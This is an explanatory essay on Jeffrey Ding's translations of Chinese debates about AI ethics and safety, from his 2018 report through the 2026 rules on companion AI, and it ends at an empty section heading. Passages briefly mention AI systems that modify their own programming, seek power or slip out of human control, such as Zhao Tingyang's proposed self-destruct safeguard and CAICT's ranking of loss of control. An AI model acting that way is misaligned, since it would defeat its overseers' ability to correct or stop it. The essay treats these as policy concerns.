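# Jeffrey Ding on China's AI ethics debates and how much they matter in practice

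## What Ding claimed in 2018, and on what evidence

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who has translated Chinese writing about artificial intelligence (AI) into English since 2018. Much of his work corrects foreign misreadings of China's AI sector, including its ethics debates. Ding argued that people in China were discussing the dangers of AI and the values it should serve, and that some of the discussion was serious, although many Western readers assumed that hardly anyone there was discussing either. He has also said that the principles these discussions produce often go unenforced, so the existence of a debate does not show how much it matters in practice.

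### A translator's method

Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at age three. He told Costigan (2020), in *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China’s AI Development*, that while studying at Oxford he kept coming across documents in Chinese media that nobody abroad was picking up. He was then a Rhodes scholar working on a doctorate in international relations, and he led research on China at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2018 he began ChinAI, a roughly weekly newsletter of translations with his own commentary, which had reached issue 365 in 2026. He summed up its purpose in *ChinAI #326* by saying that to learn about China, you should "read the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing."

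Ding told Costigan that about half of what he translated in the early years came from new science and technology outlets that publish mainly through the messaging app WeChat. He also translated official material, including a 2018 white paper on AI standards that government bodies and companies wrote together. These texts are valuable evidence because Chinese specialists write them for one another, with no foreign audience in mind. A translation shows what someone argued, but it gives little idea of how many people agree, because the translator chooses what to translate. It also cannot show whether anyone in a ministry or a company acted on the texts.

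Ding's case for the work rests on what he calls a language asymmetry. In an article for the technology site TechNode, he wrote that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big Western AI stories "within a day or two", such as a DeepMind result or an opinion piece by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, but little Chinese material reaches Western readers in the same way. TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) credits Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist of the search company Baidu, with making this observation years earlier. Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute noticed the same asymmetry in research, where many Chinese developers read and even co-author papers in English while very few Western practitioners can follow work in Chinese.

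If that is right, the fact that English-speaking readers had not heard of a Chinese debate on AI ethics was poor evidence that there was none.

### The 2017 plan and the fourth myth

Ding wrote his first long report in response to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. As translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it also called for initial laws, ethical norms and policy systems, and a capacity for "AI security assessment and control", by 2025, and for a more comprehensive body of law and norms by 2030. In *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) date the top leadership's close attention to AI from 2017 and describe policy since then as moving in cycles between control and growth.

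The word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so English references to Chinese "AI safety" can be hard to interpret. The Chinese State Council's 2017 plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, uses it for both national security and the safety risks of AI. A Chinese programme of AI *anquan* may therefore concern accidents and loss of control, hacking, or the control of online content, and often covers several of these at once. Ding still marks the ambiguity in his *ChinAI Newsletter*, where a 2026 issue gives the word as "Safety/Security".

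*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018), published eight months after the plan, set out four "myths" about Chinese AI and a correction to each. The first three were that the 2017 plan began China's AI planning, that the country's approach is top-down and monolithic, and that China is winning an AI arms race. Ding countered the third with an index of national AI potential, on which China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. The fourth myth was that China has "little to no discussion of issues of AI ethics and safety". Ding's correction reads, "Substantive discussions about AI safety and ethics are emerging in China."

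The word "emerging" makes this a modest claim. Ding wrote that one group of Chinese actors was increasingly engaged, while other leaders in Chinese AI dismissed calls for regulation and philosophising. He also found no consensus in China on where AI development should end up. The correction doesn't imply that the discussion was widespread or had influenced anyone.

Later versions of the claim are stronger. The show notes to the podcast interview *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (2020) list all four myths as claims Ding believes are untrue, although they keep the word "emerging" further down. Ding himself had broadened the claim by 2019. In the TechNode article he wrote that Chinese people, from ordinary internet users to philosophy professors, care about ethical issues in AI, and The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) shortened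 this to "Chinese people care about AI ethics." This broader claim is about attitudes, and much of its support came from disputes over privacy. For example, Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had asked a ministry to step in over alleged privacy violations by a Huawei phone, and a research centre had graded the privacy policies of 1,550 websites and apps. The 2018 claim needs separate evidence, because people can care a good deal about their data while experts say very little about the safety of AI systems.

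### The evidence for a debate

Ding's main evidence was a book, *Artificial Intelligence: A National Strategic Initiative*, published in Chinese in November 2017. Its authors came from Tencent and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The publisher's page for the English edition, Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes the CAICT centre that worked on the book as an adviser to government departments on legislation and policy, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) names CAICT among the think tanks that contribute to Chinese AI regulation. CAICT also overlaps with China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that works closely with the government. The title slide of Wang's *What we do to embrace the Intelligence new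 norm*, a presentation introducing the alliance, lists both organisations and a CAICT e-mail address.

One chapter of the book discusses in detail the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles for beneficial AI that came out of a conference in California in January 2017. Some of them concern systems more intelligent than people. In Ding's translation, the chapter calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Both phrases sound more like a demand for legislation than they should. According to the translator's notes in Tencent Research Institute's *23 "Strong Regulations" for AI* (2021), the first phrase, *jungui* (军规), literally means military rules, and the author uses it for strict rules that AI development in general should follow. The second comes from the novel *Journey to the West*, in which a monk recites a spell that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head whenever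 he misbehaves. The chapter's title has the same number as the Asilomar principles, which suggests that the "strong regulations" are largely those nonbinding principles.

The chapter directly addresses the larger fear that AI might threaten the survival of the species, and opens with Alan Turing's 1951 remark about keeping machines in a subservient position. But another of the English edition's 32 chapters, Tencent Research Institute's *AI Governance* (2021), warns that regulators who apply old rules to new industries are more likely to kill innovation. Tencent had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The mixture still helps Ding's case, since a book that covers both human extinction and heavy-handed regulation is at least dealing with a real tension.

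Ding also reported that a wide range of Chinese AI researchers were helping to translate *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report on the ethics of autonomous systems from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. This is weaker evidence than the last, because it shows that the researchers thought the report worth translating but not what they thought of its contents.

The best evidence of disagreement came from a seminar that CAICT held in November 2017, which was also the launch of the book. Representatives of the Supreme People's Court and Tencent's chief research officer attended. Shen Weixing, dean of the law school at Tsinghua University, said AI was an unalterable social trend that people should embrace rather than worry about excessively. Li Guobin, president of the Beijing Research Institute for Communication Law, argued that scholars should get ahead of the legal and policy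 problems AI could cause. Ding relied on a published account of the event and judged the views "robust" and often at odds.

That judgement is a little generous. Shen and Li differed in emphasis, but their positions were compatible. The seminar did bring together judges, legal scholars, a technology company and a ministry's research institute. *China’s Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) later found the same pattern on a larger scale, with a fairly stable group from government, universities and business shaping Chinese policy on AI ethics, and officials leading the group.

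### The figures on the other side

Ding also reported evidence for the opposite view. Of the more than 150 people who attended the Asilomar conference, only Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution, and he had left Baidu by the time Ding wrote. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that organised the conference, had funded 37 researchers and 45 publications on AI safety, none of them from a Chinese institution. Only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's open letter for a ban on autonomous weapons were based at Chinese institutions, all three at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and none on the mainland.

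Ding read these figures as showing that China had a low level of engagement with Western countries and institutions on AI safety, and they support no broader conclusion. All three measure the reach of a single American organisation. A researcher in Nanjing could have written about the dangers of AI every month in Chinese without appearing in any of them. The weapons letter is an especially doubtful guide, because signing a foreign petition on military policy may expose an employee of a Chinese state university to risks that a professor in California does not face.

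Almost nobody from China attended the Asilomar conference, yet by the end of the year a Chinese company and a government institute had published a chapter on its principles. This shows that people can engage with a debate despite having little contact with its participants. The language asymmetry predicts that Chinese specialists will read the Western discussion closely without Western specialists seeing any sign of them.

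Another table in Ding's report shows that researchers at Chinese institutions accounted for 20.5 percent of the presentations at the 2015 annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's leading meetings. Chinese researchers therefore took part in Western venues in large numbers when the subject was technical, so their absence from the safety meetings still needs some further explanation. The organisers may have had few contacts in China, or fewer Chinese researchers may have been interested. Ding's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

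A count of Chinese-language papers, courses or conferences on AI ethics would have tested the myth much better, but the report's discussion of ethics doesn't include one. Ding's favourable evidence consists of a few relevant examples, and the figures he cited as unfavourable evidence measure something other than AI ethics.

### Ethics as a route to standards

Another chapter of the Tencent and CAICT book gives a reason for taking ethics seriously that has little to do with danger. It urges China to draw up guidelines on AI ethics and to go "from being a follower to being a leader" in fields such as AI legislation. Ding connected this ambition to a contest already under way over international standards. Two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had just formed a joint committee on AI. A senior director at Huawei was to chair it, and its first meeting was to be in Beijing in April 2018. A source familiar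 with the committee's discussions told Ding that other parties had fought hard over both the chair and the venue.

China's wish to lead on AI ethics does not prove that its ethics debate was industrial strategy in disguise. Other countries have the same ambition, and according to the same book, Britain considers itself a global leader in ethical standards for robotics and AI. Ambition can even improve the quality of an argument, because delegates from rival countries go through a proposed standard line by line, and a government that wants its draft accepted needs people who can defend it. Whether a debate is substantive depends on whether the participants give reasons and disagree about anything that matters.

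A strategic motive does harm by limiting the choice of subjects, since a state that hopes to win credit abroad has little reason to invite discussion of its own surveillance. In *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, analysts at the German research institute MERICS found genuine concern for AI ethics in China alongside the government's use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. They advised European policymakers to treat official rhetoric on ethics with great caution. The motive matters even more for conduct, because a government that wants principles for a standards contest has what it needs once other countries adopt them, even if no company at home changes a product.

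### Three questions

Arguments about Ding's claim tend to conflate whether a Chinese debate on AI ethics and safety exists, whether it is substantive, and whether it changes what developers do. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next, and Ding did not separate them in 2018.

The report shows that China had a discussion of AI ethics. Its evidence of one book and one seminar is enough to refute the claim that there was "no discussion", but not the claim that there was "little". The report only partly shows that the discussion had substance. A handful of well-placed people treated the subject with some care, but the recorded disagreement is mild, and the chapter central to the case is largely a commentary on principles drafted in California. Stronger evidence came later, from the philosophers and scientists Ding went on to translate.

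The report does not establish whether the debates affected conduct. Ding wrote that the relative influence of the competing opinions on China's AI development still had to be worked out. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he called the study "just a descriptive paper" and said that the ethical principles Chinese bodies had by then begun to publish "don't have teeth" unless someone enforces them.

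## How serious and how varied the translated debates are

A substantive debate needs reasons and real disagreement. Under a stricter test, participants must also answer their opponents and name someone who would lose something because of the technology or the remedy. Published principles usually fail that last requirement, since nobody loses anything when a document endorses fairness. Four cases that Ding translated or cited after his 2018 report do better on this test than the book and seminar he had relied on before, though some do much better than others.

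### Machines more capable than people

Ding devoted *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In the headline, he asked whether Zhao was "The Bostrom of China", referring to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every respect. Zhao separates near-term worries from long-term ones. The near-term ones are unemployment, AI weapons, people's alienation from one another, and a paradox about self-driving cars that he distinguishes from the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

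Zhao regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival and sets out minimum conditions for safety. People would need practically unlimited energy, perhaps from very efficient solar power, so that they and the machines would not compete for it. Engineers would have to build in a kind of bomb that destroys the system if it tries to modify its own programming. Zhao also wants a new kind of politics based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven".

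These proposals are backed by reasons that a critic can challenge. Abundant energy removes one motive for conflict, but a superintelligence might also want land or metals. The bomb works only if a system clever enough to rewrite its own program can't disable the bomb first. A new world order would presumably require every government, including Zhao's own, to give up some of its independence.

Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist who leads a prominent laboratory at Nanjing University, took a harder line in an article for the China Computer Federation. According to Ding, he argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible. Chinese texts often use "strong AI" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can. Zhou's proposal would limit his own profession's research, and he made it in a publication that carries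 the work of China's leading computer scientists. Ding's summaries, in 2019 and in a 2023 interview, are good evidence of how far a senior scientist was prepared to go, but they leave out Zhou's reasons, so it is hard to judge how well he argued.

Zhao and Zhou also seem to have an important disagreement, because Zhao looks for conditions that would make superintelligence safe and Zhou would rather nobody tried to build it.

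### Face scans in the Beijing metro

In October 2019 Beijing's rail authorities announced a plan to scan passengers' faces at station entrances and sort people into different security channels. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that a "passenger credit system" would let people on a white list through faster. Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, attacked the plan in an essay on WeChat that Ding translated. She posted it the day after state media reported the plan.

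The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing* (2019) lists Lao's main objections. She doubted that the authorities could protect such sensitive data. They had not consulted the public or explained how the screening would work, and she feared that it would discriminate. She also argued that there was too little evidence for the official justification, which was efficiency.

Much of the essay is about how far such measures will go. Metro security had begun by checking passengers' belongings, then their bodies, and now sought to scan their faces, and Lao expected fingerprints or genetic tests to be next. Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor's social media denunciation of facial recognition* (2019) quotes passages in which her greatest fear is abuse by public authorities, since she cannot know how much property, reputation or freedom her family might lose. She asked the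 Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, to review whether the scheme was legitimate and to consider a law on facial recognition.

Lao's essay meets the test best of the four. She disputes the evidence for a particular policy, identifies the passengers it would burden and asks a particular institution to act. She is also careful to criticise from within the system. Boing Boing's writer was struck by how firmly she expected the Chinese state to respect the rule of law. That expectation may have been sincere, or it may have been the safest way to criticise.

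Lao kept up the argument in 2020, when she led homeowners in opposing compulsory face scans at the gate of their housing compound. China Digital Times' *Lao Dongyan* calls her "one of the lone voices" against mass use of the technology, which is a reason not to treat her as representative.

### Drivers and their algorithms

On 8 September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of food delivery, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. The companies Meituan and Ele.me controlled almost 98 percent of the market, and their algorithms assigned orders and set a time limit for each. According to Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, the reporters found that drivers sped and ran red lights to avoid heavy fines for lateness, and that the apps sometimes routed them against the traffic or straight through walls. *Renwu*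 also drew on Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who argued that because the state had barely begun to regulate the platforms, their algorithms mainly followed the logic of capitalism.

The companies answered within a day. Meituan gave drivers eight minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer. Many critics objected that Ele.me had passed the burden to its users. In July 2021 seven government bodies told platforms not to hold drivers to the "strictest algorithm", and a regulation drafted the next month required platforms to make sure dispatch algorithms allowed for adequate pay and rest. Meituan later said in a public filing that its app shows the longest of four estimated delivery times. An employee at one of the companies confirmed to Sheehan and Du that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering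 priority.

Of the four cases, this one has the clearest evidence of practical weight, because a public argument contributed to new rules and software changes. The timing helped, because the government was turning against its large technology companies. The drivers had much less freedom than the journalists. Police detained workers who tried to organise strikes, and Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system* describes the arrest of an organiser named Chen, who managed 16 WeChat groups for 8,000 delivery workers in Beijing.

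Journalists face limits too. According to RealTime Mandarin, censors suppressed part of the *Renwu* article while it was going viral. Yu (2026) reports in *Running for Survival* that a short documentary about Beijing's delivery riders, released in April 2026, had to be removed from every Chinese platform.

### Imported and home-grown concerns

In the 2023 interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding distinguished between concerns that had reached China from abroad and those that had arisen there. He thought that much of the Chinese discussion of bias and fairness came from norms that Western organisations had spread. He saw privacy as a home-grown concern, because the Chinese public was increasingly hostile to intrusive uses of AI. He also considered the case of the delivery drivers home-grown and called it "one of the most important tipping points".

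The distinction works well for the events that start a debate but less well for the ideas people then use. Sheehan and Du note that both *Renwu* and Sun cited American scholars, and Lao, who has done research in Germany, the United States and Japan, appealed to international privacy norms. Imported concerns can be sincere, but home-grown ones start with people who have a grievance, and a company or ministry will probably find those people harder to ignore than the readers of a foreign ethics report.

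Ding also said that more of the Chinese discussion treats privacy as protection from harms such as a hacker emptying a bank account than as a civil right that limits what the government may do. Those who hold the second view are often academics, whose position gives them some protection. A 2019 survey by the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, reported by Asia Times (2019), fits this description. Of more than 6,000 respondents, 79 percent feared leaks of facial data and about half worried about fraud and theft. The lecturer who sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over face scans was also challenging a business rather than the government.

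Lao argued that the two kinds of privacy are hard to separate in China because any data a company holds is effectively available to the government. If she is right, a law against leaks and fraud can satisfy most of the public without limiting the state's own access. Ding did see some resistance to the state itself, and pointed to the pushback, as pandemic measures wound down, against the phone health codes used for COVID control.

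### What the model papers discussed

Single essays are weak evidence of ordinary practice in laboratories. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) studied that practice through 26 large AI models that Chinese labs had released between 2020 and 2022, chosen as the most significant by size and training computation. They read the paper or official announcement for each model, and 12 of the 26 (46 percent) discussed some issue of ethics or governance. Ding was recalling this study when he said in the 2023 interview that about half of "20 or so" models had a section on such issues.

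Three subjects came up most:

- **Bias and fairness.** The paper on Yuan 1.0, a model from the hardware company Inspur, showed how a prompt about patriarchy led the model to write that fertility is the basis of women's social status.
- **Misuse.** Alibaba's team for the model M6-10T described its efforts to remove hate speech and pornography from the training data, admitted that some would remain, and recommended restricting access to certain models.
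- **Environmental harm.** Several teams discussed the energy cost of training and changed their methods to reduce it.

The result disproves the claim that Chinese labs never discussed ethics, but more than half of the projects, 14 of 26, did not discuss it. Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, had written that papers from Chinese research organisations typically did not discuss bias and ethics. The study has no matching sample of Western papers, so it can't show whether Chinese labs were unusual. Ding and Xiao warned against taking the rhetoric at face value. They also applied for access to four model platforms and found that two screened applicants fairly strictly, while the other two did not.

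These figures are now dated. Ding said in 2023 that the papers had focused on bias, fairness and toxic content and had paid little attention to AGI. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, has since reviewed Chinese safety research and found that evaluations now pay more attention to power-seeking by AI systems and to chemical or biological misuse. Research on the inner workings of the most advanced models still appeared limited.

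### Thin discussions and closed subjects

Ding conceded in the same interview that Chinese discussion of AGI and long-term safety was "not as robust and deep" as in Western countries. He added that nobody had yet compared the two conversations systematically.

An early Chinese paper, Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), shows what the weakness could look like. It traced the danger to three sources: uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable machine consciousness. The subject is serious, and co-author Huang Tiejun now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading state-backed laboratory. But Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the reasoning muddled. The 2021 paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give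 AGI human values, then calls this extremely difficult and suggests that only a full emulation of the human brain would work. Logogram complains more generally that such views have not had to survive hard argument with opponents.

Other subjects are off limits. Ding reported in 2019 that SenseTime and Megvii, two of China's most successful facial recognition companies, were involved in the mass surveillance of Xinjiang, the home region of the Muslim Uyghur minority. Although Lao could publish an attack on cameras in Beijing's metro, a Chinese professor could not safely publish one on the cameras in Xinjiang, where the abuses are far worse. Sheehan and Du write that many problems and solutions "are simply not up for discussion" under Xi Jinping. The variety of Chinese debate is therefore real, but it partly reflects what the party permits.

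### Where loss of control ranks

By late 2025, government-affiliated institutes were considering AGI, though they gave it fairly low priority. In November, CAICT published a report on AI safety/security by four authors affiliated with CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Ding noted in *ChinAI #343* that the report lists "value alignment lapses", or failures of a system to keep to human values, among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models.

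According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT prioritizes risks by their severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Loss of control over AGI would be extremely severe, but CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term and thinks the technology is immature, so it ranks as a medium-low priority. Chatbot data leaks do less damage but are likely, so they rank higher, at medium.

CAICT has reasons for this ranking, but its method is questionable. If AGI is unlikely soon, that is largely because the technology is immature, so CAICT in effect counts immaturity twice when it gives a low rank to a risk it considers very severe. A low ranking also makes more sense for a danger that people can deal with once it appears than for one that needs years of preparation. CAICT partly accepts this point by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

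Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to act sooner. In a long essay covered in the same issue of AI Safety in China, he rejected the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He proposed giving the State Council legal power to suspend the development or use of AI systems that threaten human survival, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. He also acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. This disagreement is sharper than any Ding reported from the 2017 seminar, because it concerns who may stop a developer and when.

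### Selection and sincerity

The texts Ding chose to translate may not be typical. He had never heard of Zhao Tingyang until a friend sent him the essay, and his readers voted for the CAICT report. Ding's *ChinAI #61* shows how misleading a single translation could be. In that issue, the Chinese press openly criticized the blacklists used in China's social credit systems after officials blacklisted a teacher for beating pupils. But a note Ding added later cites a survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka, in which 80 percent of 2,209 respondents approved of the systems.

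In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) report a 2021 survey of 1,032 people in China. About 77 percent thought people should develop strong AI, which put Zhou Zhihua in the minority, yet 68 percent thought it would pose an existential risk. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent held both views. The sample was not random, because the survey spread through WeChat and personal contacts. It still suggests that fear of strong AI extended well beyond the writers Ding translated, even if support for their remedies did not.

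Another suspicion is that Chinese experts talk about safety mainly to reassure foreigners. Logogram replies that most of the statements it examined are in Chinese and on local platforms, and that many were speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. Statements meant to deceive foreigners would be made where foreigners could easily find them. This defence applies well to Lao and *Renwu*, but not to Zeng Yi, the first author of the survey, who warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. Zeng has, however, made a similar case to a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, in an interview that China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpted.

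It is harder to rule out that some experts are performing for a domestic audience. Logogram thinks some may discuss safety to join a global class of farsighted scientists. Spending on safety is a better guide to sincerity than statements about it. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models and has called for much more investment in responding to risk. However, the academy he chairs has not become a major producer of safety research.

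## Whether ethics principles and rules bind Chinese companies

Ding spoke most plainly about whether ethics principles are put into practice in an interview with KAS, a German political foundation, and the University of Strathclyde. The interview is undated, but his comments on the COVID-19 pandemic and a lawsuit that was still open suggest it took place in 2020. Asked whether anyone in China implements and enforces ethics principles, he replied that many such documents, in China and elsewhere, are "aspirational" and would not become law. By then almost every organisation seemed to have a set. Tencent had adopted "tech for good" as its motto, and Megvii had promised an outside board of ethics advisers in the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale. Ding said it was tricky to work out which principles "have teeth".

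### A lawsuit and a missing board

Ding's most concrete example of enforcement was the lawsuit against a Hangzhou wildlife park that required visitors to scan their faces to enter. He called such evidence mostly anecdotal and thought the suit rested on privacy law rather than on anything written for AI. The plaintiff won, and according to MERICS, several other prominent cases followed.

The result fits Ding's guess that early AI regulation might come from applying existing law to new technology. It is little evidence that the ethics principles bind companies, because the plaintiff had a legal claim and a company's motto doesn't give anyone grounds to sue.

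Ding's example of good oversight was Axon, the American maker of Taser weapons, which at the time had an independent board on facial recognition and policing. He had seen nothing like it in China. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ran research institutes, but he wondered how much of their work concerned the companies' own ethical principles. Tencent's institute did the most on ethics, while Alibaba's focused more on market research and general legal questions. He said he would hardly know how to measure ethical oversight at Google, let alone at a Chinese company.

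MERICS reached a similar conclusion in 2021 after a broader review, finding a large gap between China's ethics principles and the standards, laws and company procedures that would put them into practice. Megvii was one of the few companies with an ethics committee, which supposedly made recommendations to the board after internal investigations and reports from whistleblowers. But one of the foreign members Megvii listed said he had never joined, and MERICS could not establish whether the committee had changed anything.

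The analysts thought the gap between ethics principles and practice existed everywhere but was especially wide in China, partly because the Communist Party relies on AI for political control. The government is also a major customer of the companies that write the principles. An ethics committee at a facial recognition company would have to be very independent to stop a sale to the police.

### How a principle becomes a test

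AI ethics principles don't bind Chinese companies when they first appear. In 2019, China's science ministry published eight principles for responsible AI, and the AIIA led the drafting of a joint pledge of self-discipline for the industry. Companies become legally bound when a regulator, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, issues "measures". These tend to be general, and Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, describes the 2023 measures on generative AI as "relatively abstract".

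Engineers learn how to comply from a technical standard. For generative AI, that standard began as a provisional document from TC260, a national standards committee. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains that regulators used the document to judge the security assessments required by the 2023 measures. A standard can therefore bind companies in practice even if its legal status is weak.

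Standards can also come before rules. Ding told KAS that most of the real work on AI governance was happening in international standards bodies, where delegates define terms such as "high risk" that later regulation can build on. China's standard-setters invite leading technology companies and universities to help draft standards, so the companies have a say in the requirements they will have to meet.

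Chinese regulators softened a demanding clause in the 2023 measures before issuing the final text. The April draft required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. In June, Ding pointed out in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that Chinese regulators often soften their drafts, as they had with rules on storing data inside the country, and predicted that they would do so again. The final text, issued in July, only required developers to take effective measures to improve those qualities. This is easier to comply with, because a company that trains a model on a large part of the web can show an inspector how it filters its data but cannot guarantee that the data are true.

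The security standard went through similar changes. An early version required developers to keep a blacklist of data sources and not train on data from them, but later drafts dropped the blacklist. TC260 had also required anyone building on another company's model to choose one registered with the authorities. Geopolitechs recounts that, after many objections from industry and experts, the draft national standard left out this requirement, which allowed Chinese companies to build services on foreign open models such as Meta's Llama 3.

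*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the final national standard has much more detail than an earlier draft on keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

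### The forecast about companion AI

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft measures for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, such as virtual boyfriends and girlfriends. Ding discussed them the following month in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. He translated a commentary by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large securities firm, who expected AI companies to object collectively.

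Chen worried mainly about consent. Under the existing security standard, a company may train on users' conversations by default if users can reach the opt-out setting in four clicks or fewer. The draft instead required "separate consent", meaning each user would have to agree specifically to this use. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that these conversations would become almost impossible to obtain for training.

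Another clause would require providers to train on data consistent with "core socialist values", the party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. Ding himself predicted that this requirement would get "watered down" because such close scrutiny of training data would be very hard to enforce. He cited Article 6, but the clause is in Article 10.

The CAC and four State Council ministries and agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

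| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Values in training data | Data must be consistent with core socialist values and reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture" | Data must meet the requirements of core socialist values; no mention of traditional culture |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for interaction data that count as sensitive personal information |
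| Users who speak of suicide | A human operator takes over and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes with suitable help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; parental consent for other such services under age 14 |
| Fines set by the measures | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

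Ding was mostly wrong about the clause he singled out. Regulators made a small concession by removing the reference to traditional culture, but they kept the duty to train on data that meet core socialist values. He was right that the final version would differ meaningfully from the draft, and regulators greatly weakened the consent rule, which he had said companies would likely target. His reason for the forecast may still prove sound, because officials can keep a clause and seldom check whether anyone complies.

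Ding's remarks from 2023 help explain why his prediction was wrong. He expected the rules on data quality to soften but the government's concern with political content to remain. Chinese authorities hold companies responsible for what appears on their services, especially services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization". The core values clause concerns both data quality and politics, so his two expectations conflicted, and the political one proved more accurate.

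The final text of the measures also has a longer list of forbidden political output than the draft. It now names incitement to subvert state power and "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The 2023 measures also kept a duty to uphold core socialist values, as ETO's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* shows.

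Strict control of political content is poor evidence that ethics principles bind anyone. According to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, the security standard is mainly meant to prevent output the party finds objectionable. This includes hate speech and bullying, which would concern ethicists in any country, as well as criticism of the party's monopoly on power. A company can work hard to suppress such criticism without checking whether its model discriminates against job applicants.

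### Who gains when a draft softens

Ding says people on panels often ask him whether Chinese companies can resist their government at all. Besides the AI rules, he cites *Financial Times* reporting that Alibaba and Tencent refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. For a compliance manager at a Chinese company, he writes, "pushing back against the government is just part of the job."

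The loan data case is good evidence that large companies have refused official requests, though it does not show how long they could keep refusing. They were also protecting a valuable commercial asset. A company that can keep its data from the state may also be able to weaken an ethics rule that would leave it with less data.

Company objections may also have weakened the rules on companion AI. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final measures as softer overall but stricter on child protection. The clause weakened the most was a protection for users, many of whom tell these services things they would tell few people. Companies had an obvious interest in weakening it, but the change does not prove that their objections caused it. Experts influence these revisions too. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*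 (2026), Ding recommended an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan that discusses how experts shaped the 2023 measures.

Because drafts get softened, they are also unreliable evidence of how tightly China controls its AI companies. Ding's interviewer in 2023 had seen a lot of discussion of how the draft data rules could cripple Chinese labs, but the final rules were much milder. For the same reason, a draft doesn't prove that China takes AI ethics seriously. A milder rule isn't always worse, however. Officials can enforce a requirement to filter data more consistently than a requirement that all of it be true, because every company would break the stricter rule and officials could then enforce it against whichever company they chose.

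In 2023 Ding thought the burden of content control might steer companies away from public chatbots and towards software for businesses. It did not have that effect. By January 2026 he was using a screenshot from Doubao, ByteDance's public chatbot, to illustrate the dispute over consent.

### Ethics review becomes a duty

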